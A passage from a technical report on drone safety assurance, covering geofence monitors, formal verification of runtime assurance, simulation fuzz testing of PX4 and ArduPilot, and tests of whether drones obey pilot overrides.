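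The same project was working on generating monitors directly from written requirements. FRET would produce temporal-logic formulas, and software from Virginia Tech would turn them into a circuit design. Engineers could then prove that the circuit matches the formulas. In 2020 the complex geofence monitor was still in progress. This method would reproduce any error in the requirement. For example, if the requirement is to signal a breach when the drone is outside the fence, a circuit that meets it will signal too late to prevent the breach.

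NASA's Safeguard is a geofence that works independently of the autopilot. Young, Dill and colleagues explain in *SAFEGUARD* that a geofence that shares the autopilot's processor and satellite positioning can fail along with them. Safeguard therefore has its own hardware and a second source of position, which in the prototype was a network of radio transmitters on the ground.

Safeguard has three boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it by a distance ε, the farthest the drone could travel after the system ends its flight. The warning boundary lies further inside, at a distance that depends on ε and a factor the operator can adjust. Both inner boundaries move further from the limit as the drone speeds up. A warning normally goes to the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. The terminate signal goes to a separate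 mechanism that can, for example, cut the motors or open a parachute.

The team verified the boundary algorithms with PVS, software that checks mathematical proofs. One of the algorithms draws a straight line outward from the drone and counts how many of the fence's edges the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The work in PVS exposed awkward fence shapes that the algorithms had to handle. The team also ran many randomised simulations with uncertain inputs and failures, partly because destroying a drone for each test would be impractical. The proof covers the geometry once the position is known, but it doesn't protect against a wrong position or an ε that is too small.

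In one series of flight tests, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area while Safeguard only recorded its outputs. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, towards a forbidden zone above an intersection. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. The drone tried twice more to complete its flight plan, more slowly each time, and the warning turned it back on both attempts. These flights are good evidence that the detection worked on that aircraft, but they cover a small range of speeds and conditions.

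### Transferring control

A correct alarm is useless if the response never starts. NASA's ICAROUS shows how this can happen even when engineers have proved important parts of the software correct.

In *ICAROUS*, Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues describe a verified detector that looks for upcoming conflicts with fences or other aircraft. A verified resolver then computes which manoeuvres would avoid them. An unverified optimiser may choose the manoeuvre that best suits the mission, and a verified check examines its choice. If the optimiser finds no answer, the resolver still guarantees a correct manoeuvre, though perhaps not the best one.

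Those proofs depend on simplified motion. The fence detector's proof, for example, requires that the aircraft move in a straight line and that the computer's rounding errors stay within known bounds. The proofs also apply to mathematical models of the algorithms rather than the actual code. The team compared the outputs of the models and the code on a set of difficult cases, which gives less certainty than proving the code correct.

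The logic that connects the modules is a separate source of errors. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, examined it with Spin, a model checker, which explores all the behaviours of a simplified system and, if one of them breaks a rule, returns the steps that led there. ICAROUS has a separate handler for each task, such as taking off or landing, and its logic runs the highest-priority handler whose starting condition is true.

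The developers already knew that the flight-plan handler did not start by itself after takeoff, and had added code to start it manually. Spin helped find the cause. The handler was waiting for the mission's status to become "flight", but nothing ever set that status. Once Humphrey and Muñoz added the missing step to the model, the handler started but ran repeatedly, loading the same plan each time. Fixing this exposed a third fault. When the landing handler took over, the logic marked the flight-plan handler as done without running its shutdown routine.

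Testing the detector alone would not have found these faults, because none of them involved a wrong distance or a badly drawn fence. A drone team should likewise test the whole sequence from the alarm to the first movement under the backup's control.

Spin verified the desired properties in the corrected model, which covered only two ICAROUS modules and their connection to a simulator, with a six-waypoint flight plan and no other traffic. Spin could not finish checking two longer properties about the order of waypoints. The model represented the version of ICAROUS used for fast simulation, which runs everything in sequence. On an aircraft, the modules run at the same time, and timing differences can change what they do.

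Humphrey and Muñoz then put the corrections into an experimental version of the code, which passed 43 of 44 integration tests. The failed test involved a module they had left out of the model, the one that monitors other aircraft. The failure doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows why a team can't extend a proof about some modules to the whole system.

### Keeping the drone safe after the handover

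If the backup cuts the motors, the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds and travels 20 metres forward. At 15 m/s and 120 metres, it falls for about 4.9 seconds and travels 74 metres. A terminate boundary set for low flight would therefore be too close to the limit for high flight.

Young and colleagues also tested Safeguard with a simulated autopilot failure. The drone did not respond to the warning and kept flying towards the forbidden zone. The terminate signal then made it land before it reached the zone. In this and many other tests, the team had the drone land instead of cutting its power, to avoid wrecking the aircraft. The flight therefore showed that the signal worked when the autopilot did not respond, but not how far a drone travels after losing power. Young and colleagues left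 a better estimate of that distance, including the effect of wind, to future work. Their options for handling wind included assuming a worst case based on the forecast and forbidding takeoff in strong wind.

A later NASA project found a way to prove that detection, handover and backup work together, without knowing anything about how the navigator makes its choices. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), model the drone's continuous motion together with the software's discrete switches. Let *S* be the safety property, such as staying in the airspace. The monitor checks a condition *M* at least once every τ seconds, and *G* describes the situations that the backup can handle. The designer has to prove three things:

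1. At the start, *S* is true, and so is *M* or *G*.
2. Whatever the navigator does between checks, *S* stays true, and if *M* becomes false, *G* is true.
3. If the backup starts when *G* is true, *S* stays true for as long as the backup runs.

It follows that *S* is always true. The team proved this general rule in PVS and applied it to three examples. In the first, a drone follows another without getting too close. In the second, a drone moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. In the third, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace.

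In the airspace example, the navigator may fly anywhere in an inner circle. When the monitor finds the drone outside that circle, the backup turns it towards the centre and flies it straight there. The ring around the inner circle must be wide enough for the distance flown between checks and for the turn, so its width is

τ√(*Vx*² + *Vy*²) + 2*R*,

where *Vx* and *Vy* are the highest speeds in the two horizontal directions and *R* is the radius of the widest turn. The inner circle's radius must also exceed 2(*Vx* + *Vy*)/ω, where ω is the turn rate, or the drone might circle without ever pointing at the centre.

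Suppose both speed limits are 15 m/s, the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds, and the drone turns at 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. The drone's top speed is then 21.2 m/s and its widest turn has a radius of 42.4 metres. The ring must be about 95 metres wide and its inner radius more than 120 metres, so the design needs an airspace over 430 metres across.

The proof assumes that the drone flies in two dimensions, never exceeds its speed limits and turns exactly as the equations describe, and the equations include neither wind nor position error. In the example above, half a turn takes 6.3 seconds, during which a 10 m/s wind would carry the drone 63 metres, or about two-thirds of the ring's width. The proof, though still correct, would not apply to that drone. Slagel and colleagues leave the difficulties of deployment outside the scope of their paper. A team using the framework would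 have to add wind to the model or fly only when its effect is small, and then measure whether the real backup turns as the model predicts.

### When the pilot and the monitor disagree

Suppose a helicopter approaches and the remote pilot steers the drone across the fence to avoid it. The monitor detects the drone heading for the fence and starts to brake. Someone has to decide before the flight whether the pilot's command or the monitor's takes priority.

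The ASTM standard allows a person to serve as either the complex function or the recovery function. The monitor can overrule a pilot who serves as the complex function, and it hands control to a pilot who serves as the recovery function. Handing over control requires a much earlier alarm. If the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond, the trigger distance at 15 m/s grows from 48 metres to 160.5 metres.

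The case for letting the monitor override the pilot is strong, because pilots get disoriented and sticks get moved by accident. During the climb to 734 feet, a working monitor for the 400-foot ceiling could have overridden the misplaced throttle stick. A monitor that any stick movement could cancel would not have protected against that mistake.

The pilot may know about something the monitor can't detect, such as a nearby helicopter. A fence monitor uses only a stored boundary and an estimate of the drone's position and speed. If the position estimate is wrong, the monitor may force down a drone that is well inside its area. US rules let a remote pilot deviate from them in an emergency, but a monitor that always overrides the pilot would make some of those deviations impossible.

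Whether the pilot can override the monitor should depend on what lies beyond the fence. If it is an empty field, the pilot should be able to override the monitor for a limited time and distance through a deliberate action, such as holding down a separate switch. If it is a crowd or an airport's approach path, the pilot should not be able to override the monitor, because losing the drone is better than letting it enter. Safeguard's two signals suit this division. A designer can let the pilot overrule the autopilot's response to a warning, but a command sent through the autopilot can't cancel the terminate signal, which bypasses the autopilot.

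The designer also has to decide when the pilot gets control back. If the monitor releases the drone as soon as it has stopped, and the pilot is still pushing the stick towards the fence, the drone will speed up and brake repeatedly. Nagarajan and colleagues note that designers must consider this rapid switching. One solution is to return control only after the drone has moved well inside the trigger distance and the stick is back in the centre.

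The testable claims must also reflect these priorities. The claim that a drone enters Position mode within one second of the pilot's command needs an exception for when the monitor is allowed to block the command. Otherwise, the test oracle will record a correctly enforced fence as a failed override.

### Monitoring actions as well as positions

Fences are relatively easy to monitor because position is a number, but limits on a robot's actions need other checks, especially if a language model chooses the actions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a separate software layer for these checks and tested it on a simulated robot arm mounted on a mobile base. The layer checks whether each requested action is permitted, watches the action while it runs, and can stop it or ask a person.

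The main experiment had 1,000 randomised trials for each method. In half of them, the robot requested something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. The new layer blocked 96.2% of these requests, as did two simpler designs that check an action only before it starts, because all three used the same rules. In the other trials, a permitted action went wrong after it began. The simpler designs detected none of these violations, while the layer detected 61.3% and reduced the rate of unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%.

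The comparison supports checking actions while they run. However, the simulation decided at random whether the layer noticed each violation, using a probability the researchers set for each of four environments. Those probabilities averaged 60%, so the 61.3% result doesn't measure how well a real detector works. When the researchers varied the probability from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. They acknowledge this dependence and say that higher sensitivity would cause more false alarms, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for that experiment.

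Qin and colleagues also point out that they distributed the runtime violations evenly among six types, whereas violations in real deployments would not be evenly distributed. The layer detected 75.8% of cases in which an action failed to produce its intended result, but only 50.3% of zone violations and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The last figure is low mainly because the layer was designed to ignore people except in the environment meant to be shared with them. If half of all violations involved people and the rest were split evenly among the other five types, overall detection would fall to about 46%.

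The layer also blocked every high-risk request that lacked a required human approval. The simulation generated the approvals at random, so this result covers only the software that enforces them, not the judgement of the people who would give them.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing the layer's checks, assuming the layer is the only route to the robot's controls. Most drones have a second route, because the pilot's transmitter communicates directly with the autopilot. A drone team using this design should keep that route open for the pilot but block the mission software from using it.

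## How simulation is used to search for breaches

The climb to 734 feet required a combination of a geofence with no breach action, a change of flight mode and a throttle stick slightly above centre on the same flight. Few test plans would include that combination. A team can try thousands of other combinations in a simulator if a program selects them and evaluates the results.

### What is real and what is simulated

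Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the real flight software and simulates everything else. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one cycle of this process, which covered a millisecond of flight in the paper's tests. The simulator calculates sensor readings from the drone's simulated position and motion. The autopilot reads them and computes motor commands as it would in the air, and the simulator uses those commands to work out the drone's next position. The flight software differs from a real aircraft's only in its sensor and motor drivers, the small programs that normally communicate with the hardware.

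In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the software runs on the physical flight controller, which receives its sensor readings from the simulator. This can reveal faults that would not appear on a desktop computer, such as a processor too slow to run a fence monitor on time. But each test requires a flight controller and has to run in real time, while software-in-the-loop tests can run faster and on many machines at once.

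Human-in-the-loop simulation adds a real person, who watches the simulated drone on a screen or flies it with a transmitter. Here "in the loop" means only that a person takes part in the test, so the drone may still be designed to act without approval while a supervisor stays "on the loop". The experiments on workload, false alarms and boredom used this kind of simulation, and only such tests can measure whether people notice an alarm. But people get tired and learn what to expect, so a test campaign with thousands of runs needs a simulated operator, a program that issues the commands a person would and sometimes, as in HIFuzz, imitates human mistakes.

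Simulators usually leave out the drone's cargo and tools as well. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 428 suspected flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot but had to drop 235 before testing, because the effect that would confirm or rule out each flaw would occur in hardware such as a camera mount or a winch. Similarly, a simulated test of a limit on delivering a flotation device can check when the software ordered the release, which is what the limit restricts, and whether the autopilot accepted the command, but not whether the device dropped.

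### A test campaign step by step

Most automated campaigns follow the same loop:

1. Choose a testable claim, for example that after a hold command the drone stays at least 5 metres inside its fence.
2. Define the scenario space, meaning everything the program may vary and the range of each item.
3. Run one scenario and record the trace.
4. Score the trace. Here the robustness value is the smallest distance from the fence, minus 5 metres.
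5. Use the scores so far to choose another scenario, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

If the program can choose among ten wind speeds, eight wind directions, ten flying speeds and 60 moments for the hold command, there are 48,000 possible scenarios. At a minute each, one computer would need 33 days to run them. Adding a sensor that may or may not fail doubles the number. Step 5 therefore largely determines whether a campaign finds anything.

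Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues tested the separation between drones on DroneReqValidator, a platform that runs and scores simulations automatically and can vary settings such as the wind. Other tools are designed mainly to choose the next scenario.

When a run breaks the claim, the program can repeat the run several times, leaving out a different input each time. If leaving out an input prevents the breach, that input helped to cause it. An engineer may then have to explain a failure with, for example, two inputs instead of 200.

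### Random sampling and search by robustness value

The simplest way to choose scenarios is at random. This doesn't require knowing where breaches are likely, and if each kind of scenario is as common in the test as in service, the share of runs that end in a breach also estimates the breach rate in service. But random testing can easily miss rare breaches. If one scenario in 1,000 causes a breach, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of finding none.

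A search guided by the robustness value uses near misses to choose what to test next. If a tailwind of 4 m/s leaves a margin of 22 metres and one of 8 m/s leaves 13, the program tries 12 m/s before 2. The search can get stuck at a scenario where every small change makes the flight safer, even though a very different scenario would cause a breach. Search programs therefore usually make some random choices as well.

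*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to test three autopilots, PX4, ArduPilot and Paparazzi, against 56 policies taken from manuals and code comments and written as temporal-logic formulas. ArduPilot alone has 1,140 configuration settings, 58 user commands and 168 environmental factors. Code analysis and trial runs cut these 1,366 inputs to 359 that could affect ArduPilot's policies.

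One policy covers ArduPilot's parachute. It may open only if the motors are armed, the drone is not in either of two acrobatic modes, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. To score a flight, the program calculates a number for each of five statements, positive if the statement is true and negative if it is false: the parachute is open (*p*₁), the motors are not armed (*p*₂), the drone is in an acrobatic mode (*p*₃), it is climbing (*p*₄), and it is too low (*p*₅). The policy's robustness value is then

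ρ = −min(*p*₁, max(*p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄, *p*₅)).

In the team's worked example, the parachute opens as the drone climbs from 104 to 106 metres. The climb gives *p*₄ = 2/106, or about 0.02, and the other three conditions hold. So ρ is −0.02, and the program reports a breach.

At each of the five earlier steps, ρ was exactly 1 regardless of the drone's altitude, because the parachute was either open or closed and a closed one gives *p*₁ = −1. The overall value therefore couldn't show which inputs were bringing a breach closer, so the program tracks the five numbers separately and reuses any input that raised one of them. The same problem arises with most authority limits, since an approval is also either present or absent. A team searching for unapproved deliveries needs some partial measure of progress, such as the software's confidence score for having found a victim.

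In 48 hours, the guided search found 156 previously unknown bugs, of which developers acknowledged 106. Random selection from the reduced set of inputs found 63 bugs, and random selection from the full set found 36. Every bug from the random searches was an arithmetic error that crashed the software. Only the guided search found cases in which the autopilot kept running and broke a rule, as ArduPilot did with the parachute.

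### Faults timed to mode changes

Sensor failures create a larger search problem, because a sensor can fail at any moment. Seven sensors can fail in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations, and an autopilot reads its sensors at least 1,000 times a second, so there are more than 100,000 possible failure cases for each second of flight. Most are nearly equivalent. For example, a compass that fails halfway along a straight leg usually has the same effect as one that fails a second later.

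Taylor and colleagues reasoned that failures matter most around a change of flight mode, when different code takes over. Their tool, Avis, first flies the mission without faults to see when the mode changes, then makes sensors fail around those moments. One bug it found occurs at the end of a landing. If the motion sensors fail less than about two metres above the ground, ArduPilot tries to return home by GPS, which is too imprecise at that height, and the drone crashes. Continuing to land would have been safer. The landing took less than 4 seconds of an 80-second flight, and the team calculated that random testing would need nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of catching the bug, while Avis took one hour.

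With two hours for each of two short missions, Avis found 165 unsafe conditions and random testing found five. A method from self-driving cars that uses machine learning to predict dangerous faults found two, or 70 when the team gave it Avis's way of ordering the search. The often-quoted figure that Avis is 2.4 times as efficient as its baseline is a comparison with this improved version. The 165 conditions came from ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the developers had confirmed. The team also put five known bugs back into the code, and Avis detected each within 21 simulations.

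In these tests, a failed sensor stopped reporting and did not recover. Avis did not simulate sensors that keep reporting wrong values, so its tests could not include an error like the altitude reading that sent a Notre Dame drone towards the ground in August 2023. The missions also had no wind and no obstacles other than the ground.

Testing around mode changes should also work for overrides. During a mode change, one part of the software may already be following the pilot's commands while another is still following the mission, so a simulated operator should send some of its commands during these changes.

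### Likely failures and cheap predictions

A guided search may find a breach that occurs only in unlikely conditions, such as a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, instead looks for the most likely way to fail. At each moment, a learning program chooses disturbances such as gusts and position errors. It is rewarded for causing a breach and penalized more for unlikely disturbances than for likely ones.

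Suppose a violent gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000 pushes a drone over its geofence. A moderate gust (1 in 50) together with a brief position error (1 in 100) does the same. If the two events are independent, the combination has a probability of 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times that of the violent gust, so engineers should fix it first. But this ranking depends on the probabilities that the testers supply. Weather records can provide them for wind, but teams rarely have comparable figures for pilots' mistakes.

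Another approach is to screen tests with a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator that predicts how a test would turn out. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, trained a small neural network on 2,716 simulations of PX4-Avoidance, software that uses vision to steer a drone around obstacles. In every simulation the drone flew a straight route past two boxes, and the network learned to predict the drone's smallest distance from a box. For a new route, the program generates many obstacle layouts, discards those with a predicted distance above 1.5 metres, and sends only a varied selection of the rest to the full simulator.

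Of 900 simulations chosen in this way, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box. The generator that produced the training data did so in 265 of 2,716 simulations (about 10%), though on a different route. If the training runs are included, the total is 640 of 3,616 (18%). The method is therefore worthwhile mainly for a team that reuses the network many times.

The network's typical error was 0.5 metres on its training route but 0.7, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on three new ones. The last two errors are almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Those two routes crossed the area with the boxes more than once, which never happened in training. With errors of that size, the network probably discarded some dangerous layouts. Nobody will know which ones, because discarded layouts are not run in the full simulator, but a team can estimate how many were dangerous by simulating a random sample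 of them.

### Language models that choose and write tests

Zhu, Skapars and colleagues (2024), in *SAFLITE*, used language models to score candidate tests from their descriptions before the simulator ran them. Given the vague goal of recognising flights with unexpected behaviour, the best model was right 68.6% of the time. When the team described the exact policy at stake in each of eight known bugs, the model rated the input responsible as highly relevant for six and moderately relevant for the other two. In one comparison on a PX4 policy about holding position, PGFuzz alone needed 269 rounds to find a violation, but only 126 with the model's help. These models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, and current ones would probably do better, but stating the policy precisely should still help both the scoring and the search.

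Language models can also write the scenarios. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, which draws on about 200 records of real drone incidents. When a developer asks for a test, such as a search-and-rescue mission, one model describes the surroundings, the mission and the properties to check, and a person reviews the description. Two other models turn this description into a mission file and simulator settings, and a fourth analyses the flight log.

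The team generated 25 scenarios for five uses of drones. Two of the researchers judged all 25 relevant, and every file passed automatic checks of its format and values. The files were for hypothetical drone systems, so passing did not mean that a drone had flown the mission. The team flew a city-surveillance scenario with both PX4 and ArduPilot but reported no new flaws. The log analysis identified all seven sensor faults that the team had inserted. Since all seven logs contained a fault, the test could not measure false alarms. Some scenarios were too detailed to run. One described how a drowning person would move in a river, which the simulators could not reproduce.

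AutoSimTest's automatic checks reject missions above 400 feet. This is a sensible way to catch a model's mistakes, but a team has to give its software an illegal mission to find out whether the software refuses it. For tests of authority limits, the checks should let deliberate violations through and label them as such.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that would use the results of one test to choose the next, which AutoSimTest doesn't do. For example, if a drone lost sight of a missing person near dense trees, in gusts and with poor GPS, the system would suggest variants with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of GPS to find out which factor mattered. The paper presents a design without an evaluation, and lists how to choose the next test and when to stop as open problems.

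### Mission-logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot

Liang and colleagues use newer models to take this approach further. Their system traces how each operator command travels through the autopilot's modules and gives a language model the relevant code. The model proposes a possible flaw, such as the drone continuing to fly after a pause command. A second program, also based on a language model, writes a test for that flaw and runs it in simulation, and a third checks the log for the predicted behaviour. Kim and colleagues had to write every policy beforehand, but this system writes a new test oracle for each possible flaw.

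Removing the hardware-dependent cases left 193 suspected flaws. The log reader filtered out 46 and reported the other 147. Two experts rejected 40 of those, mostly because the model's analysis was wrong about a command or missed a safeguard elsewhere in the code. After two duplicates were removed, 105 flaws remained. More than half concerned commands with bad values, and eight were failures to enforce a safeguard. Several of the flaws in PX4 directly affect a person's authority over the drone.

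| What the operator does | What should happen | What PX4 could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a circular fence with a zero or negative radius | PX4 rejects it | Accept it, leaving an allowed area that no drone can be inside |
| Adds a no-fly zone across the route of a mission already loaded | PX4 checks the mission again | Keep flying the old route into the new zone |
| Pauses a mission | The drone stops near its current position | Switch to Hold mode but fly on to the next waypoint |
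| Moves the home point into a no-fly zone, and the drone later returns home | PX4 checks the new home point | Fly into the zone |

A test that checks whether the autopilot enters the requested mode within one second would miss the pause flaw, because the mode does change. Checking whether the drone slows to below 0.5 m/s within seven seconds would reveal it. The cause is a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two modules acts first, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. Testers should repeat each override test many times with small changes in timing.

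The flaw with the new no-fly zone weakens a protection that operators may rely on. Before a stored mission starts, PX4 checks it only against the fences that exist at that time. An operator who draws a zone mid-flight, perhaps because a helicopter has landed there, sees the upload succeed and has no reason to doubt that the zone works.

The count of 105 is probably too low, even for the commands that the system examined. In a separate trial on 50 logs, the log reader detected 19 of 25 real flaws and raised three false alarms on 25 normal flights. If it was similarly unreliable in the main campaign, some of the 46 suspected flaws that it rejected were real.

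### Why failure counts are hard to compare

Suppose a drone leaves its fence whenever the wind exceeds 10 m/s and at no other time. A campaign of 1,000 tests with winds from 0 to 10 m/s finds no failures. A campaign of 1,000 tests with winds spread evenly from 0 to 20 m/s finds about 500. Only the scenario space differs between the two campaigns.

Changing the oracle can have just as large an effect. One PGFuzz policy requires an autopilot to keep sending a regular signal to the ground station, so every software crash violates it. That policy accounts for 82 of the 103 bugs in ArduPilot and eight of the 36 in PX4. Without it, the total for all three autopilots would fall from 156 to 66. In the surrogate study, a further 73 of the 900 simulations ran out of time before the drone finished its mission. The study did not count these as critical, although a rescue team might care more about a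 drone that never arrives than about one that passes 1.4 metres from a wall.

The number of failures a search reports also depends on what is counted. Avis found 165 unsafe conditions but ten bugs. Counting similar failures separately can also inflate a total. Shrinah and colleagues compared their entry with three others under the 2026 rules of a drone-testing competition. Theirs had the most varied box layouts, but its flight paths were among the least varied, so dozens of different layouts may have made the drone do nearly the same thing.

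A development team can still use failure counts to compare two versions of its software, as long as the scenarios, the oracle and the number of runs stay the same. If the team switches from random to guided search and finds four times as many breaches, the search has probably improved, and the drone may be no worse.

### Tests that never reach an authority limit

The competition's tests contain a route, some boxes and a score based on how close the drone comes to the boxes. They include no supervisor, approvals or operational volume. The rules define a rectangle of 70 by 40 metres, but it only restricts where testers may put the boxes, and more than half of one competition route lies outside it. The scoring therefore treats passing a box at 1.2 metres as dangerous but does not penalise a drone that avoids the box by flying 30 metres into a neighbour's airspace. These tests are a valuable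 measure of obstacle avoidance, but the scores would be the same if every authority limit were removed from the software.

Many navigation benchmarks also omit authority. *SatNav* (Jiang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) contains 118,494 navigation tasks built from satellite images of 18 cities. The software receives a written instruction, such as to follow a road and turn left at the third bridge, and sees the ground below as a drone's camera would. It can move forward 10 metres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop. The tasks test whether it can recognise landmarks, count junctions and remember how far it has gone. It cannot ask a person anything, and the task definition includes no areas that it needs permission to enter. A high score on SatNav is good evidence that software can follow a route, but the benchmark does not test whether it would ask before leaving one. Some benchmarks do address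 safety during navigation, but software can avoid danger without respecting a person's decision.

Adding an authority limit to a benchmark like SatNav would require no new images. The designers could mark an area on each map that the drone needs approval to enter, and add a fifth action for requesting it. A simulated supervisor would approve some requests, refuse others and leave some unanswered. The software would fail if it entered the area without approval, including after an unanswered request. A limit on unnecessary requests would stop it from passing by asking at every step. A run whose route never comes near the marked area would not be a valid test of the limit, however well the software navigates.

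## Testing whether a drone obeys its pilot, in simulation and in the field

Testing whether a drone obeys its pilot requires interrupting it. The Notre Dame team did this in two linked studies of DroneResponse, its emergency-response system. Both studies applied fuzz testing to a pilot's commands. In fuzz testing, a program feeds a system many unusual or badly timed inputs to see which ones make it fail.

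Jane Cleland-Huang, who leads the project, explained in the 2023 conference talk *Truth or Dare* why fuzz testing real drones is difficult. Field crews already do some by accident, when a wrong input during an ordinary flight causes a crash and exposes a weakness. Deliberate tests would find more weaknesses, but a good fuzz test makes something fail, and a real drone that fails may crash or fly away.

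### Three levels of testing in HIFuzz

HIFuzz, the method Chambers and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this danger by testing at three levels. A simulated operator runs hundreds of tests in the simulator. People then repeat some of them in the same simulator, with the transmitter they would use outdoors. A test reaches a real aircraft only after a safety review.

Each test specifies a mission, an action by the pilot, and the flight mode and mission state in which the action must happen. For example, the pilot might switch to Position mode while the drone is flying to a waypoint in Offboard mode. If the drone never reaches that state, the test is invalid.

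The team read 272 problem reports from two years of work on the system and based its tests on two incidents. One was the climb to 734 feet. In the other, a pilot took over by switching to Stabilized mode with the throttle stick down, and the drone rocked and landed hard. The team combined the relevant modes, mission states, throttle positions, winds, geofence settings and pilot actions, which gave about 160,524 configurations before varying the timing. The simulated operator ran 700 tests, less than half of one percent of that number.

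The simulated operator sent messages to the autopilot in place of the transmitter's radio signals. A separate program compared each flight log with an ideal flight. For every position in the ideal flight, it found the nearest position in the test flight, and it recorded the largest of these distances. This measure detects a drone that misses part of its route, but a drone that flies the whole route and then wanders off can get a perfect score. The team therefore used other measurements too, and called a flight abnormal if it went too high, took too long, landed too fast or did not finish properly.

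The team sorted the results into nine groups of similar flights and spent about an hour picking 29 tests for people to repeat, favouring abnormal flights and odd cases at the edges of the groups. Two team members repeated the tests, one running the simulator and the other acting as remote pilot, following prompts from a phone app. Four reviewers judged 19 of the 29 flights problematic. Because the team had picked tests that looked interesting, this proportion can't be used to estimate how often a pilot's command goes wrong.

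The reviewers immediately agreed that nine flights were problematic and eight were acceptable, but they disagreed about the other 12. In an October 2023 version of the paper, Chambers and colleagues counted 16 problematic flights, 13 acceptable ones and two they could not test. If the 29 flights they judged in that version were the same 29 that the reviewers discussed, the team later changed its verdict on at least three.

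Three tests of the kill switch show why the judgements were hard. In one, the drone landed immediately, and in another it returned to its launch point. In the third, the mission software worked against the pilot's command, and the drone had what the team called a "rather spectacular crash landing". The reviewers accepted the immediate landing but judged the return a problem too, because the pilot had ordered something else. A testable claim such as "the motors stop within half a second and stay off" would have settled the case of the return in advance, and the immediate landing might also have failed it. The simulator may have contributed to these results, since its limited handling of the kill switch had prevented the team from testing two flights in the earlier version.

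Chambers and colleagues found that the most common problem was mission software ignoring a person's command, which happened in seven flights. In six flights the pilot lost track of what the drone was doing, and in five the control sticks were in the wrong position. Some flights had more than one problem.

In another flight, the app prompted the pilot to switch from Offboard to Stabilized mode. The drone changed modes as commanded but kept rising until it was 377 metres high and more than 550 metres away. The tester then ordered it to land. The team attributed the climb to the drone's trajectory and momentum, but a drone would need an initial speed of over 80 metres per second to reach that height on momentum alone. The throttle was probably also above the hover setting.

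Human testers also revealed faults that the simulated operator was unlikely to find. On the team's transmitter, Position and Stabilized modes were one click apart on the same switch, so a pilot who pushed slightly too far would enter a mode that is much harder to fly. During one test, the pilot moved the direction stick by accident. The team planned to discard that flight but kept it because the drone deviated in ways the planned tests had not shown.

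The team ran only one test in the field, which confirmed that its new takeoff procedure, with the throttle stick centred from the start, worked on a real drone. The team did not repeat the 19 problematic tests outdoors, so HIFuzz doesn't show how many of those problems would occur on a real drone.

### A fault in one of every seven real takeoffs

For several months, DroneResponse had a fault that appeared at random in about one of every seven real takeoffs but never in the simulator. Chambers and colleagues cite this as a reason for field testing and note that some failures, especially race conditions, may occur only in the real world.

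If the simulator had reproduced the fault at the same rate, the fault would have had a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 30 simulated takeoffs. The team ran far more than 30, so the simulator was almost certainly missing whatever triggered the fault, and more simulated takeoffs would not have helped. If the cause was a race condition, the same module may always have finished first in simulation because message delays on a desktop computer differ from those on the aircraft.

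A single takeoff has an 86% chance of missing this fault, which occurs one time in seven, and a team would need about 20 takeoffs for a 95% chance of seeing it. HIFuzz's one successful field test showed that the new procedure could work, but gave little information about how reliably it would.

### How SaFUZZ specifies and judges a test

HIFuzz gave engineers limited help in finding the cause of a failure. In 2026, Chambers and colleagues published SaFUZZ, which automates much of the diagnosis as well as the tests. It uses no human testers in the simulator.

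A SaFUZZ specification lists the flight modes and mission states to test, the commands to send, the surrounding conditions and the range of delays. In the published example, the simulated operator requests one of three manual modes while the drone is taking off, flying to a waypoint, hovering, landing or shutting down. The team must also design a mission that passes through the chosen state. The simulated operator sends the command between 50 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds after the drone first reaches that state.

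The team wrote three specifications. The first covered pilot commands in five mission states and produced 3,600 tests. The second covered commands to hover, land or return under different levels of interference and produced 6,480. The third covered commands around a geofence breach and produced 1,080. The 11,160 tests took 248 hours on one computer, or about 80 seconds each.

Many earlier drone tests checked whether the drone finished its mission on time and close to its route. That check can pass a drone that ignores an override, because the drone may complete its mission perfectly even though the pilot took over halfway through. SaFUZZ's test oracle is a decision tree that checks whether the planned conditions occurred and whether the drone then did what the command required. Each branch ends in a pass, a failure or an invalid test.

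Building the tree took about six hours, plus one or two hours of corrections. Some of its early results were wrong because PX4 treats an automatic hover on a multirotor as Position mode. The tree checked for the hover mode's own name, so it reported a failure when the drone had behaved correctly.

SaFUZZ groups similar failures, picks examples from each group and runs more tests around them. It then looks for the smallest combination of conditions that always led to failure in those runs, and draws the result as a fault tree, with the failure at the top and its conditions underneath. For instance, the tree can show that GPS noise was needed to make a drone switch modes unexpectedly. The tree can only include conditions that the extra tests varied, so if none of them included wind, it can't appear in the tree even if it makes the failure worse.

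### A takeover ignored during takeoff

In one failure, the pilot switched to Position mode during takeoff. SaFUZZ ran 20 tests for each of three delay ranges.

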